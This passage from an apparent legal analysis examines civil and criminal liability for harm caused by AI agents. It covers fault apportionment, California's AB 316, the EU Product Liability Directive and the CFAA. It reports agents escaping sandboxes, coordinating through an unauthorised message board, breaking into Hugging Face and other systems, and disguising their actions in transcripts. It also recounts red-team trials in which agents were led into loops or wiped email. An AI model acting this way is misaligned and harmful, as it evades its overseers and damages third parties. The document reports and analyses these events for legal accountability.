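In the reservoir example, a jury might assign 50% of the blame to A, 30% to B and 20% to C. It would base these shares on how badly each firm behaved, because the causation test can't rank the firms when each one's error was necessary for the flood. Nobody can trace B, whose marketplace account has disappeared, and C is insolvent.

Under joint and several liability, the claimant can make any one wrongdoer pay for the whole harm. The factory owner collects $9 million from A. A then has a right to recover $2.7 million from B and $1.8 million from C, but cannot collect either sum. If liability is instead divided by share, A pays only $4.5 million and the owner bears the other $4.5 million.

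Most American states have moved partway from joint and several liability towards dividing damages by share of fault. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as repair bills, but divides damages for pain and suffering by share. Illinois generally applies joint and several liability to defendants with at least 25% of the fault, and Texas to those with more than 50%. A would owe $4.5 million if a Texas jury assigned it exactly 50% of the fault, and the full $9 million at 51%.

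States also differ on whether a jury may assign blame to a firm that nobody can identify. If it may not, A and C share all the blame. In the same proportions as before, A's share rises to 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%, and A owes about $6.4 million under division by share. If the jury may blame B, A's lawyers have a strong incentive to shift blame to it, because each percentage point they shift saves A $90,000 and nobody from B is in court to object.

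Joint and several liability can be harsh. If A had been insolvent and C solvent, C would have paid $9 million despite bearing only a fifth of the fault. But the rule gives A a strong reason to let its agent deal only with firms that A can find and that can pay. Dividing liability by share of fault largely removes that reason and leaves the loss with the factory owner, who had no say in which agents A's agent hired.

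Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, expect courts to prefer joint and several liability when agents from several providers cause harm, because working out each provider's contribution would be complex and require competing expert testimony. This fits the traditional rule, but where a legislature requires liability to be divided by share, a court must assign percentages, however rough.

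### When the claimant cannot say which firm did it

Sometimes the claimant knows who might have caused the harm but not who did. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell whose it was. The California Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. This rule could work if A's records showed that the bad forecast came from one of two careless firms. It works badly on a marketplace with hundreds of possible suppliers, most of which did nothing wrong.

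Market-share liability extends the idea to a whole industry. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court heard a case about women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy many years earlier. The women could not identify the company that made the pills. The court allowed them to sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market, with each paying in proportion to its sales.

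That was fair to the manufacturers because the pills were chemically identical, so each company's sales were a reasonable measure of the harm it had probably done. AI agents are seldom interchangeable. The pricing experiments showed that one model can behave quite differently depending on how its owner connects it to a market. Courts have also rarely applied the doctrine to products other than DES. The doctrine would make most sense for AI where several companies sell the same flawed open model with little alteration.

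Yao points to another old rule, on concerted action. Someone who acts with others under a common plan, or who substantially helps another person's wrongdoing, can be liable for the result. The rule applies well to a firm that discovers its agent is helping other agents do damage and lets it continue. It would not cover B or C, whose staff did not know the reservoir was involved.

### Parts, employees and contractors

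Two further doctrines let a claimant hold one firm responsible for what another contributed. If A's agent counts as a finished product made from parts, A is liable for defects in the whole product, including its parts. The maker of a part is liable if the part was defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made the product defective. A company that sells good brakes to a carmaker is not normally liable for a badly designed car.

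Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. They generally aren't liable for independent contractors, over whom they have less control, or for employees who have left their duties for personal business. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. Courts therefore cannot apply these rules to software directly, but scholars apply them by analogy.

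Yao discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised it to arrange access, but it never asked him to approve the sponsorship. Yao would have courts read the log of exchanges between user and agent to find where the agent departed from the task it was given. Responsibility would tend to shift from the user to the developer after that point.

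The analogy to an employer's liability gets weaker with each additional agent. *Operational Agency* describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user is a poor match for an employer here, having given a lawful instruction, not known about the copying and had no easy way to supervise it. The article proposes that courts draw a graph of who and what influenced each step, and use it to divide responsibility among the developers, deployers and users.

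Gabison and Xian suggest a simpler route, based on an employer's liability for negligent hiring or supervision. A company that picks an unsuitable agent could be liable for negligent selection and, if that agent then picks others, for negligent supervision. On this view, A was itself careless in letting its agent buy forecasts from strangers without any check, and the factory owner does not have to show that A controlled B.

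### Refining the law

Herbosch bases his case for targeted changes to tort law on the economics of prevention. The developer can usually prevent an accident at the lowest cost, because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. In principle, he would therefore hold developers strictly liable for the harm their agents cause. He makes an exception where a user knowingly accepted the risk, as when a doctor relies on a tool whose error rate she knows. He makes another where a technology brings large benefits to people who do not pay for it, and there he suggests spreading the losses across society, for example through compulsory insurance.

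Courts usually treat a harmful output as a design defect, so liability still depends on whether the developer acted reasonably. Herbosch would instead treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bad batch of steel. The developer would then be liable without any argument over alternative designs. The category is an awkward fit, as he partly admits, because developers choose their data deliberately and every copy of the model has the same flaw. But the change would spare victims some of the most technical questions in the case.

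Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) takes its answer on causation from medical cases. When a patient might not have recovered even with good care, courts award the full loss multiplied by the probability that the doctor's error caused it. Suppose the factory owner has managed to find B, and that a well-trained forecasting agent misses 2 storms in 100 while B's badly trained one misses 3. Two of every three misses by B's agent would have happened anyway, so the chance that bad training caused this one is a third. Under the ordinary test, the owner gets nothing from B, having not shown that bad training probably caused the flood. Under the medical rule, B pays a third of the $9 million loss, or $3 million.

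The difference matters for deterrence because, under the ordinary test, B would escape liability after every such flood, even though its poor training increased the number of missed storms by half. But American courts mostly limit the rule to medical malpractice, so Herbosch's solution requires them to extend it.

He also points to what scholars call enabling torts, in which negligence that makes someone else's negligence possible can itself be a wrong. C could not escape liability merely because B should have noticed the missing readings.

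### Agents that choose other agents

Herbosch sorts the parties into developers and deployers, and acknowledges that this simplifies the AI supply chain. Anita Srinivasan bases her objection on this simplification in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. She argues that current rules assume a human authorised a particular system and that the victim can identify its developer. When one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third, no human has chosen the combination.

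Srinivasan argues that this undermines three of the doctrines above. The rule on component parts assumes that someone selected the parts before the product was sold, but A's agent assembled its forecast minutes before the flood. An employer's liability assumes an unbroken chain of authority, but A may not know that C's agent was involved. Joint liability could apply in theory, but a court would need records of what passed between the agents, and most systems do not keep them.

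She proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, the instructions it received, its output and its developer. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity linking it to its developer. Finally, legislators would decide how to divide liability, which could be joint and several, divided by fault, or based on a presumption that the developer of the agent that assigned the work bears primary responsibility unless that developer proves otherwise.

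Her criticism of the component rule is hard to answer, but it is weaker when applied to negligence, because people at A did make a relevant choice. They let the agent hire any supplier when they could have limited it to an approved list. A court can judge that choice without knowing which supplier the agent would pick. So the factory owner has a reasonable claim against A under existing law, and under joint and several liability that claim may be all the owner needs.

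The claims against B and C depend on records. Those claims matter even if A can pay, because A's payment alone doesn't improve B's forecasts. Gabison and Xian likewise argue that if only the coordinating agent's owner is liable, the providers of the other agents have no reason to improve them. A could demand better forecasts or a share of the damages from its suppliers, but only if it knows who they are.

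### Two agents that talked for nine days

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and had email accounts and access to files and the chat service Discord. In one trial, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The two agents kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. They designed a protocol for working together, and Flux scheduled a task, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

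The loop cost very little, but it might have cost much more with paid tools. If the owner had sued over a larger bill, causation would have been easy to prove against almost everyone, because the loop depended on the researcher's request, both agents' replies, the owner's decision to let strangers give instructions, and OpenClaw's lack of a limit. *Agents of Chaos* lists much the same candidates for blame in another incident, when Ash wiped its owner's email setup at a stranger's request, and adds the company that trained the model.

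Herbosch's approach works well here because the researcher started the loop on purpose and is easy to identify. A claim for defective design is also plausible, because a cap on the number of replies would have been easy to add. In an earlier trial, the same researcher's side had asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed, and Ash stopped by itself after about three minutes, so it was capable of stopping.

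The trial also supports Srinivasan's point about records. It followed an accident in which Ash and Flux seemed to be stuck in a loop and their alarmed owner took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to continue. Without some record of the conversation, a court could easily have made the owner's mistake of blaming the interaction between the agents.

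However, the researcher chose both agents, so the loop does not test Srinivasan's main concern. In a trial that comes closer, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a constitution stored on a web page that the researcher could edit, and then added harmful instructions to it. Ash passed the link to a third agent, Jarvis, without being told to. If Jarvis had belonged to another company and damaged that company's systems, the company would have needed records from Ash's side to find the person responsible. All the agents in the study belonged to one research project, which could look at everything, but two competing companies would probably have to go to court for each other's logs.

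### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reports that the state's federation of labour unions supported the bill, while the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

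A therefore cannot tell a California jury that its agent ignored the gauge on its own. But it can argue that B's forecast was to blame, and B and C can likewise blame the other companies. When several companies' systems interact, the law's wording denies all of them the defence that the software acted on its own, though Srinivasan complains that it does not specify which company loses it. As Yao also notes, the law does not set out how to divide responsibility once nobody can blame the software. A court would apply California's ordinary rules, under which A would owe the full $9 million for the factory's economic losses.

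### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, in force since December 2024, will help some victims much more. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date, so older agents generally stay under the 1985 directive.

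The directive counts software as a product, which had been disputed. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists embedded software, standalone software, software as a service and AI systems as covered. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

The evidence rules are in Articles 9 and 10 of the directive, the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024). A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court will presume:

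- a defect, if the defendant withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use;
- the causal link, if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect;
- either or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

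The defendant can rebut each presumption. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover all of it from any one of them.

These rules address much of Herbosch's concern about proof, and some of Srinivasan's. A firm that keeps no logs will find it harder to rebut a presumption. But a manufacturer is responsible for another company's component only if the manufacturer supplied it or agreed to its integration. According to the directive's preamble, making a connection technically possible does not amount to agreeing to it. A developer whose agent can call any other agent on the internet could use this to deny responsibility for the agents it called.

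The company that owns the factory could not use the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for professional purposes. It would have to rely on national law, although a family whose house was flooded could claim under the directive.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped the company. In fault-based claims, it would have let courts presume causation in certain circumstances once the claimant had proved fault and harm. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect member states and Parliament to agree. Businesses harmed by other businesses' agents therefore have to prove fault and causation under national rules, which differ across the 27 member states.

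### Contracts that pass the loss to customers

Developers can use contracts to limit their losses by capping the damages a customer can claim or by making the customer reimburse them if an outsider sues. Gabison and Xian explain that a developer cannot anticipate everything its customers will do with an agent, so it does not want to accept risks it cannot estimate. They see contracts as a sensible way to divide liability, as long as legislators and courts first make clear who would be liable without one.

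A contract between a developer and its customer does not bind the factory owner. Suppose A had bought its agent from a developer and promised to cover any claims against the developer. If the owner sued the developer and won, the developer would have to pay the $9 million and then collect it from A. If A had only $2 million, the developer would lose $7 million. So such a promise protects a developer much better when its customers are large companies than when they are start-ups.

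When the promise does work, it can weaken deterrence, because the customer pays when the model fails even though the developer knows most about the model and can change it. Gabison and Xian point out that users may be unable to detect a defect or fix one they find. A big customer can demand a safer agent or a lower price, but a small business that has clicked to accept standard terms usually can't.

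The new European directive forbids manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. They can still agree to divide the cost among themselves, and a manufacturer can agree not to recover damages from a small software company whose component it uses. In the reservoir case, nobody at A had negotiated with B or C. The marketplace where the agents met could have required every seller to identify itself, carry insurance and accept a share of any damages before its agent could take work.

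## Crimes committed by AI agents

A company injured by an AI agent can win damages without proving that anyone meant to hurt it, but a criminal conviction usually requires proof of a guilty mind. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to the agents' tasks. A person who did this deliberately would be committing a crime. Courts do not treat software as a person, so a prosecutor would have to prove that someone at the company that ran the agents had a guilty mind, and possibly nobody there did.

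In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) adopts Hayward and Maas's distinction between crimes with AI, where a person uses it as a tool; crimes against AI, such as corrupting a model's training data; and crimes by AI, where the system's own choices lead to the unlawful act. He also separates criminal behaviour from behaviour that is only deviant or unlawful. Agents that exchange messages when they should be working alone are deviant, and agents that break a privacy regulation are acting unlawfully. Criminal law covers acts such as breaking into a computer, but a court can convict only if someone had the intent that the offence requires.

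### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

The Model Penal Code, a draft that many American states have partly copied, ranks the states of mind a crime can require. Suppose an engineer gives an agent a task, and the agent breaks into a hospital's database to complete it.

- The engineer acted with purpose if she wanted the agent to break in.
- She acted with knowledge if she was practically certain that it would.
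- She was reckless if she knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it would and ran that risk anyway, in a way that grossly departed from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- She was negligent if she failed to notice a risk she should have noticed.

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all count as criminal intent here. A company can be made to pay damages for negligence, but few serious crimes are based on it.

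If an engineer orders an AI agent to commit a break-in, using the agent makes little legal difference. The law has long treated an adult who sends a small child to steal as the thief, and someone who sends software is in much the same position. Convicting anyone is harder when the engineer asked for something innocent and the agent chose to break in to accomplish it.

A person can't protect herself by refusing to look at what her AI agents are doing. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That would be wilful blindness only if somebody had left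 out the monitoring to avoid finding out what the agents were doing, rather than just to save time.

### The intrusions of 2026

The Hugging Face attack grew out of tests of how well AI models find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant its agents to work separately inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, the research organisation METR found that more than 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face's own investigators thought the agents were trying to get the answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The disagreement would matter little in a criminal court, because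 the motive for a break-in doesn't change whether it was intentional.

Other intrusions came to light afterwards. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes an attack that independent researchers later traced to OpenAI's agents. It involved hundreds of packages on RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software. OpenAI's agents also targeted an Australian government website that held health information. In a different kind of case, Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

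| Incident | When it happened | When the operator knew | When the victim or state learnt | Legal action by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic disclosed the breaches publicly on 30 July | Outside the suits against OpenAI |
| RubyGems | May | OpenAI was still investigating in November | RubyGems noticed the attack and paused sign-ups; researchers named OpenAI later | Part of California's suit |
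| Australian government sites | June | By early November at the latest | By early November at the latest | Part of California's suit |
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI's account | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI announced its role on 21 July | Suits by a nonprofit (29 September) and California (16 November) |

OpenAI gives 20 July as the date it concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR did not determine when the company first became aware of the agents' unauthorised behaviour, which had involved message boards since May.

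### What the company's staff knew

Recklessness is the most promising basis for prosecuting a person who never ordered an intrusion, because it requires only awareness of the risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. The difference between ignoring and missing the signs would be decisive in a criminal case, because a manager who ignored a warning knew of the risk and may have been reckless, whereas one who missed it was at most negligent.

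The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the company turned off the classifiers that restrict harmful cyber activity and then supervised the agents poorly, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Turning off the classifiers was not necessarily reckless, since testing what a model can do is of little use if a filter stops the model from trying. But it made a secure sandbox and close supervision more important.

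Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, wrote to OpenAI that there was evidence it knew its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue. METR's assessment doesn't establish this, though he may be right. Its researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not review how OpenAI had investigated.

After July, OpenAI could no longer claim the risk was unknown. California alleges that on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, another agent escaped its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for two more hours. The consequences seem to have been minor. OpenAI could also point to its new precautions as evidence that it took the risk seriously, even if they did not work.

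Anthropic's evaluations would be harder to prosecute. If its staff believed the tests could not reach real organisations, they had neither purpose nor knowledge. A staff member was reckless only if they knew the set-up might be wrong and ran the tests anyway.

### When a company has criminal intent

Under American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of work and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909, in a case about a railway's illegal rebates. The rule applies if an engineer's recklessness was a crime, but it does not make the company guilty if no employee committed a crime.

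Some courts have combined what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Under this approach, if one engineer at a developer knew of a weakness in the sandbox and another knew that agents were looking for a way out, the developer would be treated as knowing both facts. But courts have been reluctant to combine employees' intentions, and if two engineers each wanted the agents to stay inside, combining their intentions would not show that the company wanted the agents to leave.

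Under Australian federal law, a court can find that a company had the required intent if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of OpenAI's internal culture, which is close to what an Australian prosecutor would argue. However, an employee, agent or officer of the company must have committed the prohibited act, and the law was written with human agents in mind.

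Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, propose to avoid this search for a human mind. The law firm Jones Walker summarizes their white paper on Mondaq. Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never been able to observe intent directly, so judges infer it from a person's conduct. Judges also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. On this view, an AI system can act intentionally for legal purposes without becoming a legal person, and the law can attribute its conduct to whoever developed, deployed or used it.

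Gervais and Nay list five things for a court to consider:

- how far the system departed from what a human told it to do;
- whether it pursued its goal despite obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct;
- where it was deployed, and whether the setting was high-risk.

The Hugging Face agents score highly on persistence, with about 17,600 recorded actions over five days, and on departure from their instructions. But the further an agent departs from its instructions, the weaker the evidence that anyone at the company chose what it did. The comparison with employees is also imperfect, because a clerk whose employer pays for his wrong had an intention of his own and can go to prison for it. If a court attributed an agent's apparent purpose to OpenAI, it could convict the company even though no human acted with purpose,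 knowledge or recklessness. American judges generally read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, so a change this large would probably have to come from a legislature. The proposal is more useful in civil cases, for which Jones Walker recommends it.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Two of its offences require intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. One also requires obtaining information from the computer, and the other requires recklessly causing damage. A company that recklessly let its agents escape has therefore committed neither offence unless a court treats the agents' access as the company's own intentional act. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue under the CFAA, but they face the same obstacle.

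The first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents made it harder to hold their developers liable. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon was helped by *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit held that a website can shut out another company even if users have willingly given that company their passwords. A trial judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon.

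The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, 2026 WL 2237587 (Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges held that when a customer sends Perplexity's assistant to Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). It decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and sent the case back to the trial judge.

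EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as a common-sense reading of "access". That description is probably right for shopping, because the customers had their own Amazon accounts and had told the assistant where to shop.

Nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. If the person who gives an agent its task is the one who accesses the computer, that would most obviously be OpenAI, because its staff started the tests and there was no outside customer. But the staff had assigned work inside a sandbox, so it would still be difficult to show that OpenAI intended the access. A court could also decide that the ruling doesn't apply to agents that act so independently. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) notes that the judges pointed out the limits of their holding.

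The ruling could leave a gap in liability even when there is a customer. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to find the cheapest printer, and the assistant breaks into a supplier's database to compare prices. The customer never intended a break-in, and the developer could cite the Perplexity ruling to argue that it did not access the database. The supplier might then have no claim under the CFAA against the customer or the developer.

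### Civil suits that need less proof of intent

LASST relies on California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's allegation that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone else's access to them. The word "caused" may cover more conduct than "access" in the federal law. But the Ninth Circuit thought Amazon's claim under the same California law would fail for the same reasons as its federal one. A California court does not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law, but may find it persuasive.

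The complaint also cites AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The law helps with only part of the case, because LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

California's Unfair Competition Law generally requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST does not claim that anyone hacked it, but argues that it meets this requirement because it spent its own resources responding to OpenAI's conduct. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, as long as the spending was separate from the cost of suing. LASST wants an order that would keep OpenAI's systems out of other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*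 (2026).

Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November, alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a large number of people. The state does not have to show a loss of its own, and neither claim generally requires proof that OpenAI intended the intrusions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

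California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which would hardly deter a large AI developer. If each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counted, the total would be $88 million. The other remedies listed in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, an injunction and the surrender of any profits made through the misconduct, could matter more. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed.

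Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The attorney general wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would extend the CFAA to companies whose agents hack without orders. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill's two standards for liability. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop either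 of them.

The standard for operators needs careful drafting, because an agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense. Hawley has described the target as users who deploy agents recklessly, which would mean the recklessness is the user's. The standard for developers is tougher, because "had reason to know" is the language of negligence. An executive could face prison over a danger she had not noticed. In practice that may rarely matter, since the leading developers test their models for hacking ability and know the results. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

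It will also be hard to decide how closely a company should have supervised its agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that agents act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A jury could hardly require a human to approve every action, but it could ask why a training run continued for two hours after an alarm.

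Hawley argues that developers will pay more attention to safety if they are liable for what their agents do, and that companies should not be able to call their products uncontrollable while avoiding responsibility for them. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies because a company can stop feeling "morally bound". The bill would also remove the need to stretch the CFAA's idea of intentional access.

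RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that only the people who commit a crime should answer for it, and compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison works when a criminal misuses an agent, but no criminal was misusing the agent in the Hugging Face case. The article also warns that heavy liability would slow American companies in competing with China, and several Republican senators share this concern. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, legal experts at a panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

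The threat of prison may also make companies less open. Much of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the developers' own reports, and lawyers would advise a company facing prosecution to publish less. Prosecutors could reduce this problem by offering leniency to companies that report early, as they do with cartels.

The law firm Dickinson Wright notes that one major AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can settle who pays damages, but it cannot transfer criminal guilt.

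The bill was still a proposal in November. Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and has to start again.

### What investigators can find out

Police depend on someone noticing a crime and working out who did it. Hugging Face noticed the intruders, but OpenAI identified them as its own agents. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI was still investigating its role about six months after the attack. California says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27. Most of these incidents may have harmed nobody, but outsiders cannot check that without the company's records. Those records may also be unreliable, since METR found that agents had successfully disguised what they were doing at some point in about 7% of the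 transcripts it evaluated.

A state can demand documents, as California did with a subpoena in October, and 15 states have joined in asking OpenAI for answers. But a subpoena is useful only once the authorities know whom to ask. A duty to report incidents would help them find out, provided the company notices the incidents.

Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, and Nvidia agreed to buy it. Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST, said he then decided that somebody had to sue. A prosecutor can bring a case even if the victim takes no legal action, but usually needs the victim's evidence and witnesses. A platform that earns its revenue from AI developers may not want to help prosecute one.

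Foreign victims face further obstacles. The Australian police could investigate the intrusion into the government's websites under Australian law, but the logs and the engineers are probably in the United States. The police would have to request evidence through a mutual legal assistance treaty, which can take months. To extradite an engineer, they would normally have to show that the conduct was a crime in both countries, so the CFAA's requirement of intentional access would apply again. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, doesn't remove this problem, because its offence of illegal access also requires intent. The convention does require countries to hold a company liable when poor supervision made a crime possible, but only if a natural person acting under the company's authority committed that crime.

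When people deliberately use agents to hack, their intent is plain, and under the Perplexity ruling they are the ones who access the computer, but the police may never find them. If someone downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and runs it on their own machines, no provider can read the logs or close the account. Several people may have modified the model before it reached that person, and the original developer may be unable to tell who has a copy. Even when investigators identify the hackers, they may be unable to arrest them. RedState's example is a group that the security company Proofpoint tracked as it impersonated Trump administration officials to deceive AI experts. The group is in China, where an American warrant has no force.

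## Rules set in advance for fast and irreversible harms

Damages and prison sentences come after the harm, so they prevent it only if the threat of them makes people careful. That can work even for a harm that takes one second, as long as whoever might cause it has money to lose and expects to be caught. If the threat fails, a court can do very little about some harms. A judge can order a factory to stop polluting a river while most of the fish are still alive, but nobody could have obtained an order in the nine seconds a coding agent took to delete PocketOS's database. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts answer legal questions about AI agents slowly and after the event, if at all.

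Other harms may take months to develop, but nobody can undo or pay for them. Damages cannot bring back someone who has died, and a developer whose system helped to start an epidemic could not cover the cost. Publishing an open model is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall it once others have copied it. Precautions against both fast and irreversible harms have to be in place beforehand, and a legislature or regulator may have to require them. Stock exchanges have operated under rules of this sort for decades.

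### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that rises and falls with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in share prices. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the volume that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

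The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share markets, describe what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. By 2:41 these traders held more contracts than they wanted and began selling too, often to each other. That raised the trading volume, which the fund's program used to decide how much to sell. Suppose the market trades 20,000 contracts in a minute, so the fund's program sells 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has appeared.

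In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 E-mini contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then, the E-mini's price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software, which halts trading when the next trades would move the price too far, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Some sellers held back and some buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

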